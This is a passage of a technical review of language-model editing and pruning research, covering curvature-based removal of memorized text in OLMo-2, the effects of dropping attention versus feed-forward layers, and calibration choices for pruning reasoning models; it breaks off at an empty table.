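A component's strength doesn't show how many texts depend on it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, therefore ranked components by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss rises when its weights change in a given direction. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$ of a well-trained model, the average loss $L$ rises by about

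$$L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature in every direction.

For a single memorized passage, curvature is high in some directions because a slight change to the weights can spoil the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions, so averaging curvature over many texts ranks directions that many inputs share above those that only a few use. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest averages 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage averages 1. This ranking doesn't require labeling the memorized passages.

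Merullo and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, edited OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. One of its feed-forward matrices has 45 million weights, so the corresponding part of $H$ would have about $2 \times 10^{15}$ entries. They used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller matrices:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}]$$

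Here $a$ is the input to the weight matrix, $g$ is the gradient of the loss at its output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over about 20 million tokens of text. Let $v_j$ be an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The edit then has three steps:

1. Write the matrix as $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$, where $C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$.
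2. Sort the components by their estimated curvature, $\lambda_i \mu_j$, and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total.
3. Set $C_{ij}$ to zero for all the others.

A component ranks highly if inputs often point strongly along $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to outputs along $u_i$. After searching for settings that suppressed known memorized passages, the researchers kept 60% of the total curvature in the gate and up matrices of layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32 layers. Because they kept the highest-ranked components first, they kept at most about 60% of the components, and probably far fewer.

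A memorized training passage counted as exactly recited if the model, given 64 tokens from it, continued with the next 48. The edit reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations that were not used to choose the edit's settings, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After BalancedSubnet, a method that trains on a list of passages to forget, the model could still recite 60% of the quotations.

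An edit based on singular values did about as well as the curvature edit on the same tests, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, so curvature wasn't clearly necessary. Curvature had a clearer advantage on quotations in a 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for singular values. In the larger model, the curvature edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

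### What OLMo-2 lost and kept

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited 7-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. Scores are in percent:

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
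| TriviaQA with an article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| BoolQ (questions about a supplied passage) | 86.3 | 85.4 | 99% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 93% |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 108% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

On TriviaQA, supplying the relevant Wikipedia article greatly reduced the damage. This fits the common view, but the design of the experiment favours it, because the edit doesn't change the attention layers, which retrieve the answer from the article. Merullo and colleagues did not test whether removing low-curvature components from attention would have a similar effect.

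The gains in logic are too small to show that the edit improved reasoning. The gain of 4.8 percentage points on Boolean expressions is 12 questions out of 250. In the example that Merullo and colleagues present as an improvement, the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true and also groups the terms incorrectly, but the two mistakes happen to lead to the right answer. The safer conclusion is that logical reasoning mostly survived, at about the same modest level as before.

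### Why arithmetic suffers along with memorized text

Reasoning mostly survived the edit, with arithmetic the main exception. One GSM8K problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model wrote the same working as the original, correctly finding 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language explanation of the work, attributes the lower maths scores largely to such slips. That is plausible, but it relies on examples rather than a count of the different kinds of error. Results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, support it: accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on mathematics questions but barely changed on computer science questions.

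The rough rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in feed-forward neurons offer an explanation. Very few texts need a neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, so its average curvature is probably low, like that of a memorized passage. Rare facts have the same problem. Accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy on more common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed little. The edit seems to remove whatever the model rarely uses, whether or not it is memorized text.

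LASER also cut late feed-forward matrices, but it had the opposite effect on rare facts. The two studies used different models and methods, and their searches had different goals. Sharma and colleagues chose the cuts that gave the most correct answers, while Merullo and colleagues chose those that best suppressed recitation.

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the arithmetic result. The model may have memorized some sums, or it may use a precise and sophisticated method that few texts require. The edit's location could also matter. The edited layers, 23 to 25, are in the part of the stack where Nikankin and colleagues found neurons producing arithmetic answers in Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 blocks. Editing other layers might have spared arithmetic and damaged something else.

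Arithmetic may also be easy to break in general, since one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single middle layer can damage even elementary calculations. At a similar perplexity, BalancedSubnet harmed OLMo-2's arithmetic much less than the curvature edit did, lowering GSM8K only to 61.0% and multi-step arithmetic to 27.2%. This suggests that general disruption to the model doesn't fully explain the curvature edit's effect on arithmetic. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because BalancedSubnet trains the model to keep its performance on ordinary text.

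### Extensions in 2026

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on models small enough for each layer's curvature to be calculated without K-FAC. One was a three-block transformer that read input-output pairs, worked out the linear rule connecting them, and applied it to a new input. Early in training, it learned to handle unfamiliar rules, but it later memorized the limited set of rules in its training data and became worse at new ones.

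Keeping only the high-curvature directions in the second feed-forward layer reversed part of this decline. The model did worse on memorized rules but better on new ones, where it recovered roughly half of the gap to its best performance earlier in training. Doing the same to the attention layer in that block made the model worse on both. These results directly support the common view, though only in a tiny model with a single task.

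It also helps explain the arithmetic result. Applying a linear rule requires multiplication and addition, yet the model got better at it after the edit. Every training example required that calculation, so the weight directions used for it probably had high curvature. In OLMo-2, by contrast, only a small share of the training text requires any particular sum.

The choice of data for measuring curvature also matters. Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier with wrong labels on 10% of its training images. When they measured curvature across the whole network using only correctly labelled images, the high-curvature directions were mostly used for the real task. When the sample included the wrong labels, they could no longer separate the real task from the memorized labels, although some individual layers still showed a difference. They warn that the pattern could change in larger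 models. They didn't test language models, so the ranking of tasks from recitation to logic still comes from OLMo-2 7B.

*CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to add information to a model rather than remove it, editing along low-curvature directions to avoid disturbing the model's other abilities. The OLMo-2 results suggest that such edits risk damaging rare facts and parts of the model's arithmetic, which these directions can already contain.

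### Memory savings and the choice of directions

Neither edit saves much memory as performed. An engineer can store a low-rank matrix as two thin ones, as in a LoRA adapter. For GPT-J's best CounterFact cut, with a rank of about 40, the number of values to store is

$$40 \times (4{,}096 + 16{,}384) = 819{,}200$$

instead of 67 million. But this is only one matrix in a model with 6 billion parameters, so the saving is about 1%. Even that requires storing the thin matrices instead of multiplying them back together.

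The curvature edit doesn't compress the model, because each edited matrix keeps its original size and full rank, and almost none of its weights are zero. Storing only the remaining coefficients $C_{ij}$ wouldn't help, because each matrix would also need its two full sets of eigenvectors, which contain 138 million numbers, three times as many as the matrix itself. The edit also changes only six matrices, which hold about 4% of the model's parameters.

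For compression, the more useful result is that a single feed-forward matrix can contain both weights used across many inputs and weights that store specific memorized content. Protecting attention while cutting feed-forward weights indiscriminately would damage both. Compression methods that use calibration data have a similar weakness to the curvature edit, because general web text could make the weights used for arithmetic look unimportant. A sample with many worked calculations would probably protect them better.

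## Removing whole attention or feed-forward layers

*What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that removing whole attention layers harms a model much less than removing whole feed-forward layers. Mistral-7B, which has 32 blocks, averaged 70.3% on eight benchmarks. It averaged 69.8% without eight of its attention layers and 53.4% without eight of its feed-forward layers. This is unexpected if attention does the reasoning and feed-forward layers store facts, because removing attention layers should then make a model reason badly, while removing feed-forward layers should mostly make it lose facts.

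The model still had 24 attention layers, so this result doesn't show that reasoning can do without attention. In theory, a few attention layers are enough for many lookups in a row, and in Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted version of Llama-3-8B, two layers of communication were enough to add three numbers. A model could rely on attention for every multi-step answer and still have more attention layers than it needs.

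### Scoring the layers

He and colleagues drop the layers that change the residual stream least. For an attention layer that receives $h_t$ and adds $a_t$, the importance score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{h_t \cdot (h_t + a_t)}{\|h_t\|\,\|h_t + a_t\|}$$

averaged over the tokens of a sample text. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the layer's input and output, which equals 1 when both point in the same direction. If $a_t$ is at right angles to $h_t$ and a tenth as long, the score is 0.005. If it is half as long, the score is 0.11. Feed-forward layers get a score in the same way. The idea is not new, since *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) used the same similarity to choose layers in much smaller models.

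The score measures the size of a change but not its function, so it could miss a small addition that determines which tokens a later attention head attends to. He and colleagues also found similar scores on web text, code and mathematics problems. This makes the scores easy to compute, but a score that hardly varies with the task is unlikely to identify the layers a model needs for mathematics.

It does identify layers that a model doesn't need for ordinary benchmarks. This table shows Mistral-7B's average accuracy on four of the eight benchmarks, where the intact model scores 67.0%. The last column averages five random choices of layers.

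| Attention layers dropped | Lowest scores first | Last layers first | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| 8 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 49.6 |
| 12 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 39.4 |

Removing eight attention layers at random lowered performance by 17 percentage points, so attention layers are not expendable in general. The expendable ones are mostly near the top of the stack. Removing up to eight layers, starting from the last, worked as well as using the score to choose them.

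### The comparison at equal size

Eight feed-forward layers of Mistral-7B hold 1.41 billion parameters, while eight attention layers hold 0.34 billion. The comparison between 53.4% and 69.8% is therefore between a large cut and one about a quarter of its size. The next table orders He and colleagues' results by the number of parameters removed, calculated from the models' published dimensions.

| Model | Layers dropped | Parameters removed | Average accuracy |
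|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | none | – | 68.2 |
| | 8 attention | 0.84B | 68.1 |
| | 4 feed-forward | 0.85B | 66.9 |
| | 16 attention | 1.68B | 66.1 |
| | 8 feed-forward | 1.70B | 61.9 |
| Mistral-7B | none | – | 70.3 |
| | 12 attention | 0.50B | 67.3 |
| | 4 feed-forward | 0.70B | 66.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | none | – | 73.9 |
| | 32 attention | 4.8B | 73.8 |
| | 8 feed-forward | 5.6B | 72.5 |
| | 40 attention | 6.0B | 71.5 |
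| | 48 attention | 7.2B | 66.9 |
| | 16 feed-forward | 11.3B | 65.9 |

In Llama-2-13B, it is still better to drop attention layers than feed-forward layers. In Mistral-7B, attention layers lose this advantage because dropping four feed-forward layers frees 40% more memory than dropping 12 attention layers, with almost the same loss. In Llama-2-70B, dropping 32 attention layers does almost no harm, but beyond that point, dropping feed-forward layers does less harm for the memory it saves. Grouped-query attention probably explains much of the difference between models. Llama-2-13B doesn't use it, so its feed-forward layers are only twice the size of its attention layers. In the other two models, they are more than four times the size.

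Deeper cuts to Mistral-7B favour feed-forward layers more clearly. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, dropped up to 16 of its attention layers, or 0.67 billion parameters, which is nearly the size of He and colleagues' four feed-forward layers. The two studies score some benchmarks differently, so the table gives the change from each study's own intact model, in percentage points:

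| Benchmark | 16 attention layers dropped | 4 feed-forward layers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | −13.1 | −8.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | −33.5 | −3.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | −7.4 | −3.8 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | −1.1 | +0.7 |

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a newer model, Gemma-3-4B. In the paper's tests, dropping 23 of the model's 34 attention layers removed as many parameters as dropping four of its 34 blocks, but did far more damage.

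Dropping attention layers is still the better way to gain speed. With 2,048 tokens of input and 2,048 of output, dropping eight attention layers made Mistral-7B 23% faster, while dropping eight feed-forward layers made it only 6% faster. Dropping an attention layer also removes its share of the KV cache. The two kinds can also be dropped together. When He and colleagues ranked all the layers of Llama-2-13B together, the first 18 dropped were attention layers, and later drops included feed-forward layers. With 31 layers dropped, the model kept 90% of its score on the MMLU exam questions.

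The results on individual benchmarks fit the common view poorly. MMLU draws heavily on knowledge, yet Llama-2-70B scored 68.5% on it intact and 69.1% without 16 feed-forward layers. The same cut lowered its score on BoolQ, where the passage supplies the answer, from 83.8% to 53.6%, which is close to guessing. In Llama-2-13B, dropping 16 attention layers lowered MMLU from 55.1% to 48.2%, while dropping 16 feed-forward layers lowered it only to 54.5%. He and colleagues dropped only the feed-forward layers with the lowest scores, so the remaining ones may well hold the facts, but the dropped layers were clearly doing something other than storing the knowledge that MMLU tests.

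### Why late attention layers change so little

In the journal version of this work, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) name three causes: attention outputs are small, the vectors at different positions are too similar, and most heads attend to very few tokens.

The first cause is partly arithmetic. The residual stream vector tends to get longer as layers add to it, so an addition of a given length changes its direction less in later layers. Averaging also shrinks an attention layer's output. If a head averages $n$ unrelated vectors of the same length, the average is about $1/\sqrt n$ as long, or a tenth as long for 100 tokens. This may be why He and colleagues found the same redundancy in models with random weights, whose heads spread their attention widely. In checkpoints of the open model MAP-Neo-7B, attention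 layers scored lower than feed-forward layers at every stage of training, and the gap widened as the feed-forward scores rose.

The second cause limits what a head can contribute wherever it looks. Write each value vector as the average over all positions plus a difference, $v_s = \bar v + e_s$. The attention weights sum to one, so

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s = \bar v + \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, e_s$$

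If the differences $e_s$ are small, the head writes nearly the same vector whatever its attention pattern. This is a mild form of the rank collapse that Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas studied, and *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) makes the same connection. The last layer is an exception in Llama 2 7B and 13B, where it changes the vectors more than any other layer does.

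Similarity between token vectors may also explain why dropping feed-forward layers is so harmful. He et al. report that dropping them severely weakens a model's ability to tell tokens apart. Feed-forward amplification slows rank collapse, and losing some of it evidently matters even when the residual connections remain. If so, part of the damage is a general disruption that has little to do with facts or reasoning.

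The third cause has an extreme form, in which a head looks almost only at the first token. Most models put the same marker at the start of every text. The marker can't read ahead, so its vector is the same in every text too. A head's combined value is

$$A_{t,1}\, v_1 + \sum_{s=2}^{t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

and if $A_{t,1}$ is 0.9, only a tenth of the weight is left for the actual text. Heads probably behave this way because of the softmax, which makes the weights sum to one even when the text contains nothing relevant. The marker is a harmless place to put the surplus.

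Sok and colleagues measured the average attention weight that each head gives the first token in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, then removed one head at a time. Removing a head with a high average had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy. These heads were concentrated in the deeper layers, though Llama-3.1-8B also had some in its early layers, and removing those occasionally lowered accuracy. The test may overstate how idle the heads are, because the researchers measured attention only as the models began to answer exam questions. They would have missed any head that becomes active only in the middle of a written calculation.

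Some of this redundancy may be avoidable. *When Attention Collapses* (Sanyal et al., 2026) reports that GPT-2-family models can match larger ones with far fewer layers if developers train them for it. This differs from deleting layers after training, because the smaller model's layers learn to work without the missing ones.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

All eight of He and colleagues' benchmarks are multiple choice. The test software calculates the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. The model writes nothing, whereas solving a mathematics problem in practice requires it to write the solution.

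He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, tested both abilities after dropping layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Scores are in percent:

| Benchmark | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
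| MBPP (short programs) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

This is the most direct test of whether a model can lose attention layers and still do written mathematics. Dropping eight attention layers did not lower the model's multiple-choice scores, but it got a quarter fewer GSM8K problems right. Dropping eight feed-forward layers left it unable to solve any problem, but that cut was again four times as large. A fair comparison would drop about two feed-forward layers, and the study has no such result.

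Removing either type of layer hurt reasoning and factual recall about equally. Without the attention layers, the model lost 25% of its score on both GSM8K, which tests reasoning, and NQ-Open, which tests factual recall. Without the feed-forward layers, it lost nearly all of its score on both. If attention layers handled reasoning and feed-forward layers stored facts, each removal should have lowered one score much more than the other.

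In their 2024 paper, He and colleagues also tested two base models and two versions fine-tuned for mathematics on GSM8K. Three of the four lost little accuracy when fewer than eight attention layers were removed. The fourth, a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, deteriorated quickly. Its base model is poor at mathematics, and the researchers suspect that an ability gained only from fine-tuning is superficial. The base model's stability is weak evidence of robustness, because it answered few questions correctly even with all its layers.

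Removing eight attention layers can also stop a model from producing coherent text. In an example from He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 72 to a GSM8K question about hair clips with either four attention layers or four feed-forward layers removed. With eight attention layers removed, it began a sentence and then wrote strings of digits. On this one question, the model failed after losing about 0.23 billion attention parameters but still answered correctly after losing about 0.8 billion feed-forward parameters.

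Removing single heads can produce an even wider gap between the two kinds of test. Sok and colleagues removed an eighth of the heads in each model, choosing those that attend most to the first token:

| Model | Multiple choice, intact | Multiple choice, pruned | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 66.9 | 49.1 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 | 64.1 | 39.2 | 26.3 |
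| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 | 64.3 | 86.1 | 31.7 |

All three models lost less than a percentage point on multiple-choice questions, but Qwen3-4B, by far the best of them at mathematics, lost 54 points on GSM8K. At least in this model, heads that seem to do nothing for picking an option are evidently important for writing a solution.

### Small errors in long answers

He and colleagues explain the gap by following the errors from the residual stream to the output. Pruning changes the score of each possible next token $i$ by some amount $\Delta z_i$. For small errors, the distance between the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$ is about

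$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{i \sim p}(\Delta z_i)$$

at the usual sampling temperature of 1. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, but errors that differ between likely tokens change what the model writes. A multiple-choice answer changes only if the errors put a different option in front, and the model makes that choice once, after reading a prompt that pruning hasn't altered.

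A model has many more chances to make a mistake when it writes out its answer. If a GSM8K solution takes 100 tokens and each token independently has a 0.3% chance of a fatal mistake, about a quarter of the solutions would fail, since $0.997^{100} \approx 0.74$. A wrong token also becomes part of the input for later tokens. With eight attention layers removed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced outputs close to the original model's at the first generated token, but they diverged sharply within a few more. None of these experiments measured the much longer chains that reasoning models write.

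Pruned models do often retain an answer that they fail to write. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) set half of Qwen3-8B's weights to zero and tested it on questions that the original model could answer both in its own words and from a list. The pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12% of these questions in English and 39% in Swahili. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". (The second answer is vaguer but true, so strict marking probably exaggerates the loss a little.)

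In these cases, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Sampling ten answers instead of taking the most probable one nearly eliminated the difference between the original and pruned models. At least one of the ten was right for 57.0% of questions in the original model and 56.3% in the pruned one. Adding one worked example to the prompt also cut the difference in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

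This is more encouraging for short factual answers than for reasoning. The right token has to rank first again only once or twice in a short answer, but at every step that matters in a written solution. Because the study pruned individual weights throughout the model, it shows a weakness of multiple-choice tests but not which kind of layer causes it.

Multiple-choice tests also favour cuts near the top of the stack. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, used the logit lens after every block to measure how far the correct option was ahead of its strongest rival:

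$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(z_{i,\text{correct}} - \max_{j \ne \text{correct}} z_{i,j}\Big)$$

The average runs over $N$ questions. The margin was negative in the early blocks and turned positive quite suddenly, at block 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, block 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and block 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. When the researchers removed whole blocks one by one, accuracy held up until they began removing blocks from before this point. Accuracy then collapsed, and the margin stayed negative through to the output. Further training improved a Llama-3-8B model that had lost 12 blocks, but failed to restore accuracy in one that had lost 13.

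Blocks above that point may be unnecessary for multiple-choice questions because the model has already chosen an option, but a model that writes an answer needs them for other things. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that produce arithmetic answers in layers 24 and 29 of Llama-3-8B, well above block 18. An engineer who relies on multiple-choice scores could therefore remove the layers that do arithmetic without seeing the scores drop.

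### Lost arithmetic

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* reports that pruning spares some long answers and harms some calculations that take a single token, so small errors in long texts are not the whole explanation. The researchers removed one block at a time from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Performance on news summaries mostly held up, but mathematics and programming scores fell sharply when certain blocks were removed. The researchers also used 200 small problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of each answer. Accuracy still dropped when they removed blocks near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

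Programs failed for a similar reason. Without block 23, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often left parentheses unbalanced. Nepal and colleagues had found that this block was critical for mathematics and that both its attention and feed-forward layers contributed.

Retraining recovers multiple-choice performance much better than mathematics. After removing a quarter of the blocks from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers trained it on answers that the intact model had written. It regained about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests and 63% on tests of written answers. They also tried training all the weights on GSM8K problems alone, which should favour GSM8K as much as possible:

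| Model | Intact | After pruning | After retraining on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |

Much more retraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half of its blocks removed, was retrained on about 94 billion tokens. After some further training on written answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the full model's score. The final version of Minitron went through more training stages, so this figure may understate what is possible. All these results come from removing whole blocks, and retraining might work better after removing only attention layers.

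### Confidence, long prompts and text retrieval

Accuracy can also hide changes in how confident a model is. Tropeano and colleagues dropped attention layers from five models and compared confidence with accuracy. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

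where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into group $b$. If a model is 90% confident on average in one group and right 70% of the time, that group contributes an error of 20 points, weighted by its size. Dropping up to eight attention layers usually cost less than 6 points of accuracy. The calibration error often grew in the Mistral and Llama models even where accuracy was stable. In the Qwen models it improved on tests of whether a text is positive or negative, possibly because confidence and accuracy fell together.

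Some accuracy figures were also erratic. On a set of film reviews, dropping one attention layer raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 62.3% to 78.0% and lowered Mistral-7B's from 85.8% to 77.7%. It's unlikely that one layer was reducing Llama's accuracy by that much. The models answer these tests with a one-word label, so a slight shift in the relative probability of two labels can change many answers at once.

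Tropeano and colleagues did not test feed-forward layers, arguing that dropping them does too much damage. They based this on a comparison of equal numbers of layers rather than equal numbers of parameters. They also cite Shao and Wu as claiming that feed-forward layers are critical to reasoning, but Shao and Wu argued almost the reverse, that the output projection matters most.

The case for dropping attention is weakest on tasks that require a model to gather information from a long text. He et al. gave a long-context version of Llama-2-7B up to 14,000 tokens of labelled messages from bank customers, then asked it to sort new messages into 77 categories. Accuracy was 65.6% for the intact model, 48.0% without eight attention layers and 39.0% without eight feed-forward layers, and they concluded that attention was again the better choice to drop. But one feed-forward layer in this model is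 as large as two attention layers, so the fair comparison is between dropping eight attention layers and dropping four feed-forward layers. Without four feed-forward layers, accuracy was 54.6%, and it was higher than without eight attention layers at every prompt length. Accuracy was also slightly higher without two feed-forward layers (62.4%) than without four attention layers (61.4%), but each test used only 100 messages, so this difference could be chance.

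In text retrieval, attention layers matter more than feed-forward layers. A retriever turns a query and each document into one vector apiece and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. When He and colleagues dropped eight attention layers from E5-Mistral, a retriever built from Mistral-7B, its average score on 13 collections fell from 58.9 to 53.4. Dropping eight feed-forward layers instead lowered the score to 56.8, although it removed four times as many parameters. Dropping feed-forward layers did less harm on 12 of the 13 collections, and it slightly improved the model's results on two collections of factual claims.

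E5-Mistral has the same architecture as the model that could lose eight attention layers without lowering its multiple-choice scores, so the difference probably comes from the retriever's task. A retriever must collect the meaning of a whole text in a single vector, which only attention can do, and it never has to produce the next word.

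## Pruning weights and heads in reasoning models

Removing whole blocks severely damages models that write long chains of thought. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLMs to LRMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on worked solutions and then removed about six of its 32 blocks, using four methods to choose them. Even after retraining, its average score on five hard reasoning benchmarks fell from 35.7% to about 20%. It solved six of the 30 AIME problems before the cut and at most one afterwards. When they removed 40% of the model, the best score came from a method that narrows every layer but keeps all the blocks. Smaller cuts spread across the model may therefore preserve more of its reasoning than removing whole blocks does.

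### Choosing weights by reconstruction

The finest possible cut sets single weights to zero. One-shot pruning does this without retraining and handles each weight matrix $W$ separately. Let $X$ hold the inputs that the matrix receives on the calibration text, with one column per token. The goal is a matrix $\hat W$ with many zeros whose outputs stay as close as possible to the original ones:

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \|WX - \hat W X\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } S \text{ nonzero entries in } \hat W$$

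There are far too many combinations of weights to try them all, so pruning methods use shortcuts. *OBC-Prune* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for the two most common ones. Wanda scores each weight as

$$s_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot \|x_j\|$$

where $x_j$ is the row of $X$ with all the values of input $j$. Deleting only this weight changes the output by $w_{ij}$ times the input, so the score is the size of the resulting error. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 2 scores 1, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 20 scores 2. Wanda would delete the larger weight first.

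SparseGPT also considers how the inputs vary together. With $H = XX^{\top}$, it scores weight $q$ as

$$\frac{w_q^2}{(H^{-1})_{qq}}$$

and then adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted one. Suppose two inputs always have the same value and their weights are 0.3 and 0.5. SparseGPT can delete one weight and raise the other to 0.8 without any error. Wanda would delete one and leave the output too small.

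Setting scattered weights to zero saves little time. Ding and colleagues note that GPUs typically run faster only when more than 90% of weights are zero, while language models usually break down beyond 50%. Some GPUs can also run faster when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this pattern restricts which weights a method can delete.

### Calibrating on the model's own reasoning

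Both scores depend on $X$, so the calibration text affects which weights are kept. Engineers usually take this text from C4, a large collection of web pages. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* that C4 is the wrong text for a reasoning model, and that mathematics problems without their solutions aren't enough either. A reasoning model may read a short problem and then write thousands of tokens, so nearly all the inputs to its matrices come from its own chain of thought. If an input is large only during a calculation, it will be small on the problem text alone, and the method will delete weights that the calculation needs.

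Their remedy is to let the intact model solve the calibration problems, writing up to 8,192 tokens for each, and to add those tokens to $X$. They pruned several reasoning models with SparseGPT, using a million calibration tokens of each kind. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 at 50% sparsity, in percent, with the total evaluation time in minutes in brackets:

| Model | Intact | Web text | Problems only | Problems and chains |
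|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.2 (23) | 35.6 (157) | 49.6 (155) | 66.4 (57) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.6 (23) | 74.4 (135) | 81.2 (116) | 90.0 (35) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 94.1 (50) | 87.8 (171) | 88.0 (124) | 91.0 (85) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.6 (8) | 50.8 (46) | 65.4 (31) | 71.4 (19) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.4 (13) | 81.8 (41) | 89.2 (40) | 90.4 (27) |

Lucas and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model pruned using web text as calibration data took almost six times as long as the intact model and got more answers wrong. When they used the model's own reasoning chains as calibration data, the pruned model took one and a half times as long and kept 96% of its accuracy. They attribute the slowdown to longer chains, though they report time rather than token counts.

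The chains can come from another model. When the researchers calibrated the 7-billion-parameter model on chains from the 14-billion-parameter one, it scored 87.6% instead of 90.0%, a difference small enough to be partly chance. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) and a separate 2025 paper with the same main title also recommend calibrating on the model's own chains.

MATH-500 is fairly easy for these models, and pruning causes larger losses on harder problems. At 50% sparsity, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 63.3% to 50.0% with its own reasoning chains as calibration data, to 30.0% with problems only, and to 3.3% with web text. Weights that look unimportant on general text can be essential for mathematics, as in Merullo and colleagues' edit of OLMo-2.

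These experiments set the same fraction of every matrix to zero, so they can't compare attention with feed-forward layers. They do show that a model can lose half the weights in each kind of layer and still solve most of the problems it could solve before.

### Chains that never finish

Longer chains could mean that pruned models need more steps to reach an answer, or that they reach it and keep going. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined what pruned models write when they reach the token limit. They pruned with SparseGPT, using calibration data from *OBC-Prune*, which gives more weight to the influential steps of correct solutions and less to those of incorrect ones. The limit was 16,384 tokens, and an answer counted only if the model finished its reasoning and committed to it.

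The next table covers only the harder MATH-500 problems that each intact model had solved. The columns show the percentage of these problems with each outcome after pruning.

| Model | Sparsity | Still correct | Never finished | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
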